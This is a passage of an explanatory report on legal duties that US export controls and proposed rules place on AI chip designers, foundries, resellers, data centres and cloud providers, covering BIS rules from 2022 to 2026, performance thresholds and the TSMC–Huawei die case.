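# Supply-chain accountability for advanced AI: the duties of chip designers, hardware makers and data centres

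## Which firms handle an AI chip, and what can the law ask of them?

Supply-chain accountability for advanced AI means the legal duties that governments place on the firms that design, manufacture, sell, house and rent out AI chips. An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models that is powerful enough to fall under export controls or a proposed rule. Most of the duties come from US export controls, which restrict what firms may send, and to which countries and customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces those controls. Since October 2022 it has used them chiefly to limit China's access to compute, the processing power used to train or run a model.

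A chip changes hands several times before anyone uses it. The firm that knows most about the chip usually knows little about its eventual user, and many of the rules are designed to work around this lack of knowledge.

### From the design to the rented machine

An Nvidia H200 that ends up in a data centre in Malaysia passes through several firms on the way. Nvidia, a US company, designs the chip but has no factory to make it, so it sends the design to TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC or a specialist packaging firm then mounts the finished silicon beside stacks of fast memory, most of which come from South Korea. Nvidia sells the packaged chip to a server maker such as Dell or Super Micro, which typically builds eight of them into each server. A large customer may buy the server directly, while a smaller one is more likely to buy it from a reseller,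 which bought it from a distributor.

In Malaysia, a data-centre operator provides the building, power and network, and may own the server or house it for someone else. A cloud provider rents out the compute, and the customer who trains a model on it can be in another country and own no hardware.

Ownership passes by contract, so there are many exceptions to the usual pattern shown in the table. For instance, big cloud companies sometimes buy chips directly from the designer and pay a server maker only for assembly.

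| Firm | Usual location | Who owns the chip at this step | What the firm can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | United States | The designer, from the foundry's delivery until its own sale | Direct buyers, serial numbers, later requests for repairs and software |
| Foundry | Mostly Taiwan, some in the US | The foundry, until it delivers to the designer | The design file and the firm that ordered it |
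| Packaging firm | Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia | Usually the designer, which pays for the work | What goes into the package, and for which designer |
| Server maker | Taiwan, Mexico, the US, South-East Asia | The server maker, or a cloud company that supplied the chips | Which chip went into which machine, and the first delivery address |
| Distributor and reseller | The buyer's region or a trading hub such as Singapore | Each in turn | The next buyer and its stated purpose |
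| Data-centre operator | Anywhere with enough power | The operator, a cloud provider or another tenant | The machines themselves and their power use |
| Cloud provider | Often a different country from its customers | The cloud provider or a leasing company | Accounts, payments and how much compute each customer uses |
| Final user | Anywhere | Usually someone else | Its own work |

No firm in the table sees a chip's whole path. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for *Should We Track AI Chips?*, and he named two features of the trade that help smugglers. First, US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the chips are made outside the United States, where US investigators find it harder to notice a missing chip or to step in. Second, designers often do not sell to the end user, and each resale is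 another chance for diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a place, user or use that its licence or the law does not allow.

### When US law reaches a chip

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over an H200 chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, even if the chip never enters the United States. It does so through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software. BIS defines a direct product as the immediate product made directly by using that technology or software. The rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip because the leading foundries depend on American design software and manufacturing equipment. For these chips it applies whatever the destination, and BIS kept that worldwide scope when it last rewrote the regime in November 2026, according to law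 firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

The basic legal tool is the export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a given country, user or use. Exports, re-exports and in-country transfers can all require one. An export sends the item out of the United States, as when Dell ships the server from Texas to Malaysia. A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, as when a distributor in Singapore sends the server on to Malaysia. An in-country transfer gives the item a new user or use without moving it across a border, as when one Malaysian company sells the server to another. The regulations use "exporter" only for a person in the United States who has the authority to decide on and control the shipment, so they often add "reexporter" and "transferor" to cover the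 other two cases.

Whether moving a chip requires a licence depends on the chip's performance and destination. On 19 November 2026, BIS added a licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying recipients headquartered in the US, provided the seller reports the transaction.

BIS also requires a licence when the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), which includes China. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement applies wherever the company takes delivery. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese for this purpose, so a seller has to find out who ultimately owns its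 customer, which is much harder than checking a delivery address.

The remaining factor is the end user, which BIS defines as the person abroad who receives the item and ultimately uses it. This excludes forwarding agents and other intermediaries, so the company named on a purchase order may not be the end user. The definition fits cloud computing poorly, because a customer who rents compute uses a chip without receiving it. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud lay outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So for most of the period since 2022, a Chinese company that could not buy an H200 could rent one abroad without a licence. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap by requiring a licence for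 chips that go into certain data centres.

### How much a seller has to find out

Many of these duties depend on what a firm knew. The regulations define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday speech does, to include both positive knowledge of a circumstance and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", as quoted in a commentary published by NYU. Investigators can infer this awareness from a firm's conscious disregard of facts known to it. The wording has been in the export rules since 1996, and US anti-bribery law has applied the same test since 1988 to companies that pay agents and avoid asking where the money goes.

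The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out a "Know Your Customer" procedure for sellers in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*. The seller first looks for red flags, which are signs that an item may be heading for the wrong place, user or use. If it finds none, it may take the customer at its word. Otherwise, it must inquire and then reassess everything it has learned. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flags. If not, the seller should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS and wait.

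BIS lists 29 red flags. The older ones apply to any trade, such as a buyer who will not discuss what the product is for, offers cash where the terms call for financing, or names a freight forwarder as the final destination. Several newer ones suit the chip trade better. One is a distributor ordering equipment that it could never use itself, so that the real owner is unknown. BIS adds that a seller of advanced computing items would typically know who the owner is. Another is a request to service or upgrade an item whose licence history looks doubtful. The last entry would require a seller who knows that a customer has owners on a US restricted-party list to work out what percentage they hold. BIS suspended that entry in November 2025, and the suspension is due to end on 9 November 2026.

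This duty is weaker than its name suggests. A bank must verify who its customers are even when nothing looks odd, but under the general export rules a seller who notices nothing suspicious has no duty to verify unless a specific provision imposes one. The ban on self-blinding keeps the standard from being empty. A firm may not tell its sales staff to avoid discussing end use, and BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. Management also cannot plead ignorance of what employees learned, since the law can attribute their knowledge to the firm. The guidance does not change the regulations, so a firm's liability still depends on how the regulations define knowledge and on the rules that use that definition.

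One of those rules, General Prohibition 10, applies to more than sellers. As the law firm Davis Polk describes it, the rule bars anyone from financing or otherwise servicing an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A bank that lends against a shipment of smuggled servers can break it, and so can an engineer who repairs them.

### Four kinds of duty

With these tools, a government can ask a firm to design its product a certain way, check the buyer, keep and report records, or refuse or cut off service. How well a duty suits a firm depends mostly on what the firm can see and what it still controls.

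Design duties suit the chip designer and almost no other firm, because a foundry manufactures the file it receives and a reseller cannot alter the silicon. A server maker can add features to the machine around the chip, but those are easier to remove. So far US law has influenced design mainly through performance thresholds. BIS rates chips by total processing performance, which is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The H200 scores about 15,800. Under a January 2026 rule, chips that score below 21,000 and fall below a limit on memory bandwidth can get individual review for sale to China, while BIS presumes that it will refuse anything faster. This gives designers that want to sell to China a reason to keep their chips below the limits. The proposed Chip Security Act would regulate design more directly by requiring location verification,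 a way of checking where a chip is after its sale.

Each firm in the chain has to check its own customers, because the duty falls to whichever firm deals with the buyer. A foundry checks chip designers, and it can also check their products using a method the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes for estimating a chip's transistor count from the area of the silicon and the density of the manufacturing process. A reseller checks the company that will install the servers, and a cloud provider checks its tenants. Each firm sees only one step ahead, so a single careless or dishonest firm can undermine the checks made by every firm upstream. BIS has begun to respond by making the firm at the top answer for conduct further down. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter that wants to sell to China to certify that the recipient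 will rigorously check its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

Every firm can keep records, and the export rules already include a five-year retention period. The most useful records are probably those a firm creates anyway: serial numbers at the designer and the server maker, delivery papers at the distributor, and customer accounts at the cloud provider. Reporting means the government receives such information without having to ask for it. With certification, a named firm also vouches for the facts, and the regulations prohibit it from misstating them. The January 2026 rule uses both. The applicant must state how many units of the chip it has shipped to customers in the United States, certify that sales to China and Macau will not exceed half of that number, and list the remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places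 including China, Russia and Iran. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts. It has limited means of its own for detecting diversion. Feldgoise lists trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary disclosures and inspections abroad, and most of these depend on what companies record or choose to disclose.

Any seller can refuse a sale, but after delivery only firms with a continuing relationship with the user can cut that user off. A cloud provider can close an account within minutes, and a data-centre operator can disconnect a machine. The designer and the server maker can withhold repairs, spare parts and software, though this takes longer to have an effect. A reseller has nothing left to withhold once it has been paid. This is a problem for regulators, because a reseller is often the last firm that knows where a chip went.

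### The US regime, 2022 to 2026

BIS built this system through a series of rules, and it has reversed itself more than once.

- October 2022: On 7 October BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, as the Bureau of Industry and Security later summarised, along with certain activities of US persons.
- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the chip controls after public comment. Among other changes it reset the performance thresholds, which caught chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits.
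- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued two rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up worldwide licensing in tiers and a first control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives its effective date as 13 January, with compliance generally due from 15 May. The other rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, set out checks for foundries and packaging firms.
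- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Many accounts call this a withdrawal, but the text stayed on the books for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster describe continuing uncertainty about which parts still counted. The foundry rule remained in force.
- January 2026: From 15 January BIS replaced its presumption of denial for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review, subject to the certifications above. The presumption still applies to companies with Chinese headquarters that want the chips delivered elsewhere.
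- November 2026: BIS announced its rule on remote access in a press release dated 15 November, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It filed the text on 16 November, and the rule took effect on publication three days later. The same document formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the checks for foundries. It is an interim final rule, which means that it binds firms now while BIS takes comments, in this case until 19 January 2027.

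### The defense bill for fiscal year 2027

All of these are agency rules, which BIS can change without a vote in Congress. The National Defense Authorization Act could make parts of the system harder to undo. Congress passes this defense policy bill every year, and members regularly add measures to it that might not pass alone.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and the Senate committee reported its own on 16 June. In mid-July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China. The full House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the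 week before. Democrats in both chambers said they objected to the war in Iran, so the narrow House margin is weak evidence of how much support chip controls have.

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that draws on both versions. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, described three chip measures in it. One would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and another would require businesses to track their chips. The third, the MATCH Act, would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told them that the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for 18 months, and would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access.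 If he is right, the bill would prevent the Department from entirely dropping the approach of its November rule.

As of 8 December, neither chamber had voted on the negotiated text. The House copy, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), still had a blank bill number. Shepardson and Freifeld expected a House vote as early as that week. The July vote was on an earlier version, so it does not count as final passage. Both chambers have to approve the same text and send it to the president before any of its chip provisions can become law.

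## Why regulate hardware and cloud firms as well as AI developers?

Most of the rules described so far bind firms that sell or house chips, although much of the worry behind them concerns what people do with AI models. Regulating only the developers of those models would leave gaps. A finished model is a file, and anyone who downloads or steals a copy can run it on a fairly small number of chips, so a regulator who waits until a model is finished will miss many of its users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) concludes that rules on the use of models would not, by themselves, protect against the most severe risks. Rules on development apply earlier, but they often rely on what developers report about themselves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers can supply a second account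 of the same activity, since they already measure the computing they sell.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and measure their speed. And very few firms make the chips or the machines that produce them. The paper rates compute high on all four properties, and rates data, algorithms and talent no higher than medium on any. These ratings are judgements from early 2024, and later evidence supports some of them better than others.

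Large data centres are fairly easy to detect, at least when somebody already knows about them. They need cooling equipment too large to hide easily, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, based partly on satellite pictures. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022.) Satellite pictures can also show that a company's claims are false. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in the United Arab Emirates whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion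 in August.

Finding an unknown site is much harder. The same study judges satellite imagery poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch, and no satellite can see the chips indoors. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide by November 2025. Epoch AI was still expanding its search, so the other 85% was not necessarily hidden, but the gap suggests that a regulator who wants a full list would need the firms to provide one.

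Excludability has proved less reliable. In a 2026 analysis of Huawei's chip production, Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the company's leading 2025 chip found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. It estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and its breakdown implies that roughly a third of them will depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Renting chips abroad gave Chinese companies another way around export controls. Even so, the controls seem to have an effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, and names export controls as a constraint on the quality and number of Huawei's chips.

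Comparing chips is harder than counting them. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT at low-precision arithmetic but only twice as fast at moving data to and from memory, which matters more for some work. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that the H100-equivalent, a unit based on arithmetic speed, is an imperfect guide to real performance. Outsiders also struggle to tell who is using the chips. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products. Google presumably knows this split, so a duty to report it could resolve the uncertainty.

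According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google also designs chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share of all compute sold since 2022 at around 25%, and about three quarters of that share runs on chips Google designed itself. A duty that applies only when a designer sells a chip would not cover any chip that Google keeps for its own use.

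The larger threat to concentration is a separate Chinese supply chain. Sastry and colleagues warned that export controls give China more reason to build one, which would eventually weaken the controls. This looks some way off. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments preserve the narrow supply chain by letting chipmaking equipment go only to places likely to comply with a future inspection regime.

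### What a cloud provider can do, and what it can see

Heim and colleagues give cloud providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days to train a model.

As securer, the provider guards the building, updates the machines' built-in software and keeps intruders off the network to prevent theft of the model. Heim and colleagues think that good practice by both provider and customer will stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. As record keeper, the provider records who the customer is and what they rented, so that investigators can trace a harmful model back to a company. As verifier, it compares the customer's account with actual usage. If a developer says it trained several small models, the provider can check whether the machines behaved as if they were training a single large model.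 As enforcer, it can withhold the chips until the developer proves that it has notified the government of a training run above a legal threshold.

The provider could keep most records itself and release them to the government only when it suspects a violation or receives a lawful request. Heim and colleagues also want to separate verification from enforcement, because an order to cut off a customer may be based on police intelligence that the provider never sees.

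A cloud provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work without opening the customer's files. Its billing records show which chips the customer rented and for how long. Its maintenance systems record power use and traffic between machines, and sometimes how heavily each chip is used. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collect this kind of data to keep their services running well. Large-scale training tends to leave a recognisable pattern: thousands of chips under fairly constant load, regular exchanges between them, and little traffic with the outside internet.

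A cloud provider can calculate from the bill alone the most compute a customer could have used. An H100 chip performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 10,000 of them rented for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) could perform roughly 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below 10²⁶, the main reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI, which was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly double the maximum and take it past the threshold. The provider would then need usage data, or an explanation from the customer, to tell whether the customer had crossed it.

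The cloud provider still could not tell which model the customer trained, on what data, or whether anyone tested it for safety. Heim and colleagues say that checking this is currently impossible without access to the customer's code or data. Even sorting workloads by type is uncertain. Researchers have built classifiers that distinguish AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but mostly on jobs they ran themselves. A 5% error rate may also be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

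The scheme works best when the provider and the developer are separate companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers, own very little of their hardware, according to Epoch AI. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, however, use chips owned by their parent companies, which would have to police themselves. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers in such cases. The problem may grow, since Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in investing in their own compute.

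### Two different aims

People defend chip rules for two reasons that are easy to confuse. One is to keep a rival state, in practice China, from matching US computing power. The other is to stop anyone, including a US company, from developing dangerous AI. The same data-centre inspection might serve both goals, but the goals imply different standards of success and burden different firms.

In support of the first aim, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The aim concerns the gap between the two countries, so a control can succeed even if some chips get through. The duties fall mainly on exporters and on cloud providers with foreign customers, and don't cover what an American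 company trains in the United States.

Limiting dangerous AI everywhere is far more demanding. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments can rule out covert, dangerous development if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for other work. They would have to track domestic buyers, military programmes and Chinese chips as well as exports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes tracing chips through purchase records and sending inspectors to suspected sites. It argues that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

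The two aims also differ in how much leakage is acceptable. A hidden cluster the size of Huawei's Horinger site would amount to about 0.35% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026, which hardly affects the balance between countries. But Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could simultaneously support dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At that rate, the hidden cluster could support a couple of them. Whether that is alarming depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous.

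The table compares the duties that each aim suggests. The middle column mixes existing US rules with proposals. Almost everything in the right-hand column is either a proposal or something that a proposal would logically require.

| Firm | To keep chips from a rival state | To limit dangerous AI anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Keep exported chips below performance limits and check where they go | Build in a way to tell training from everyday use, whoever the buyer is |
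| Foundry | Check whether a restricted company is behind an order | Report all AI chips it makes, so that no batch goes uncounted |
| Server maker or reseller | Check foreign buyers and their owners | Record every sale, including domestic ones |
| Data-centre operator | Keep the chips on site and restricted users out | Register large clusters and admit inspectors |
| Cloud provider | Screen customers for links to restricted countries | Look for large training runs by any customer and stop unauthorised ones |

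*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on someone being able to check how buyers use a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and keep restricted parties from renting equivalent compute. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* similarly argues that without some form of customer check for cloud services, the US government cannot know how China is using the compute it has.

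The aims can also conflict. A worldwide limit on dangerous AI would need China's cooperation, or at least leverage over China. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" in which countries get advanced chips in return for adopting oversight rules. An exporter that wants to preserve a lead over China has no reason to offer it membership, and China has less reason to accept if it no longer needs foreign chips.

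### Objections to regulating through compute

Many critics start with efficiency. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of performance with fewer operations each year, and better chips make each operation cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold gradually stops covering the models it was written for. Sastry and colleagues conceded this in 2024 but argued that the most capable models would still need ever more compute. Spending since then supports their argument so far. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

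This is a good reply if the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, but much weaker if the danger begins at some fixed level of ability, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling. Some specialised models never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, around a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Biden's executive order tried to allow for this with a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Regulators can keep lowering thresholds, but each cut brings in more firms whose work is harmless.

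Developers can also spread training over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In distributed training, one company coordinates several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Power shortages give companies a strong commercial reason to do this. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips over the internet with no central owner. By mid-2025, startups had used chips on different continents to train models of about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), though these scored lower than conventionally trained models of similar size.

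Kryś and colleagues reply that distributed training changes where the compute sits but does not reduce how much a developer needs, so export controls remain relevant. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that spreading a large run over small sites is feasible but costs more, and recommends registering clusters and tracking chips. If he is right, regulators should rely less on spotting large data centres. That strengthens the case for duties on the firms that make and sell chips, because a developer who spreads machines over many sites still has to get them from a supplier.

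Customers also object that oversight could expose their secrets. Usage records can show rivals how much a company spent on a model, and a central store of such records would attract spies. The usual answer is to collect only the billing and machine data described above, and only for very large customers. "Confidential computing", which uses protected areas of a chip to prove facts about a job without revealing its contents, might eventually allow closer checks, but Heim and colleagues say it needs more development. These measures do little to reassure foreign customers. A French company would have to accept that its American cloud provider might report its training runs to the US government, and the EU's top court has already struck down two arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States.

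Heim and colleagues largely accept the further objection that a company renting out machines is in no position to decide whether someone else's model is dangerous, and their proposal does not require it to. A cloud provider would check only whether a training run is large enough to need approval and whether the customer has it, much as an airline checks a passenger's identity and refuses boarding in cases the law specifies, without judging the passenger's character. This only works if a public body can judge models and has the power to grant or refuse approval. Heim and colleagues say that the US government would need new legal authority before providers could halt training on its behalf. Without that authority, a provider that halted training would be applying its own terms of service.

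The remaining worry is that these duties will entrench the largest companies. A firm the size of Microsoft can absorb the cost of a compliance department more easily than a new cloud provider can. Defenders answer that the rules should exempt small-scale computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so narrowly targeted rules would leave almost all computing unaffected. But exempting small customers does not help a small provider that wants to serve large ones. Heim and colleagues accept that the burden could increase the biggest cloud companies' share of the market, and suggest open-source tools to make compliance easier.

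A market with few suppliers is easier to supervise, but it also gives those suppliers more power over everyone else. Sastry and colleagues add that controls would increase the state's power, and that large companies might try to turn that power to their advantage. They recommend legal safeguards on any controls and regular reviews of which chips still need to be controlled.

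## What must chip designers and foundries do before a chip is sold?

A chip designer has to classify its own product before anyone ships it. The export rules list AI chips under entry 3A090, and the designer uses a chip's speed and size to work out whether it belongs there. A foundry has a harder task because it has to judge a chip that another company designed and may have described dishonestly.

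### How a designer works out whether a chip is controlled

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs an AI model. The formula counts this as two operations, which is why it includes a 2. Datasheets normally count the same way, so the designer can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the inputs. If the chip has several processing units, the designer adds up their scores. If the chip handles several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

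Including the bit length lets BIS compare chips that use different number formats. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. This area includes only silicon with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that leading foundries use.

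A chip falls into the main category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower category, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Data-centre chips in the lower category can qualify for a licence exception that is not available to chips in the main category. Gaming chips and other chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both categories if their TPP is below 4,800.

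Nvidia's published specifications put the H200 far above these lines and the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market, just below them.

| | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second, 16-bit | 989.5 | 148 |
| TPP (multiply by 16) | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Logic silicon | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density (TPP ÷ area) | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Result | In 3A090.a, since 15,832 exceeds 4,800 | In neither category: TPP below 2,400, density below 3.2 |

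The H200's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, twice the figure in the table. The higher figure includes the speed gained from "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. BIS does not count that gain.

Without the density test, a designer could split one controlled chip into two smaller ones and sell them in pairs. If each half had a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 400 mm², its TPP would be well below 4,800, but its density would be 7.5, so both halves would still fall into the main category. A data-centre chip with a TPP just short of 4,800 would need about 811 mm² of silicon to stay out of that category, which is close to the largest single die (piece of silicon) that chipmaking machines can print.

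### Chips that designers build to fit under the line

Nvidia has redesigned its products around these limits more than once. The October 2022 rule combined a processing threshold with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. BIS learned that some chips outside its controls could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, and in October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density.

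The H20 came next, with a TPP only 32 points below the 2,400 line. It delivers about 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance on a full-size die. The large die keeps its performance density down, and the same performance on 740 mm² of silicon or less would have put the chip in the lower category. Nvidia made a similar change to a gaming card. The standard RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, over the line for gaming chips. The RTX 4090 D, which Nvidia sells in China, has about 11% fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

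TPP also leaves out memory speed, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when a company is running a finished model for its users. The H20 can move about 4,000 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, more than the original H100. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip was below every published threshold. The government began granting licences that summer.

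That episode shows the trade-off in using a numerical threshold. A designer can know years before production whether it will be able to sell a chip freely, and anyone with the datasheet can check, but the designer also has a target to aim just below. BIS can overrule the numbers with a letter to one company, as it did with the H20, but then a designer that has followed the rules can suddenly lose its market. Revising the thresholds often is probably the better remedy, though each revision so far has come about a year after the chips it was meant to catch.

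### How TSMC's silicon reached Huawei

Thresholds also depend on truthful descriptions of the chip. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die made by TSMC. US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence since 2020. The die had apparently come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC, which had made a matching part for Sophgo, stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

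In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. Sophgo was one of 16 additions, 14 of them in China and two in Singapore.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, and cited an estimate by Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of the matching design. The penalty figure came from unnamed sources, and BIS had not announced a charge or a settlement at that point. A fine could not recover the dies, and Epoch AI reported TSMC dies in Huawei's leading 2025 chip, which suggests that Huawei was still drawing on foreign supplies well after TSMC cut Sophgo off.

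A foundry in TSMC's position has a partial excuse. BIS acknowledges that contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse its customer's design file, and that the file may not reveal the chip's performance. The red flag that BIS had given foundries was also too narrow. It applied to products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory in AI chips, but BIS later concluded that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance thresholds. A customer could order a die with fewer than 50 billion transistors and have another firm package it into a more powerful product.

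### What the foundry rule requires

BIS published its foundry rule on 16 January 2025. The rule requires a foundry to assume that an advanced chip is controlled until someone BIS trusts vouches that it is not, whereas the general export rules let a seller who sees no red flag take its customer at its word. BIS tightened these checks again in November 2026, so foundries have to read the steps below together with that later rule.

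The presumption covers any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or with non-planar transistors. That takes in phone processors and many other chips that have nothing to do with AI. A foundry or packaging firm that wants to ship one must treat it as a 3A090.a chip for data centres, with every licence requirement that follows. The presumption binds only foundries and packaging firms, and they can overcome it in three ways:

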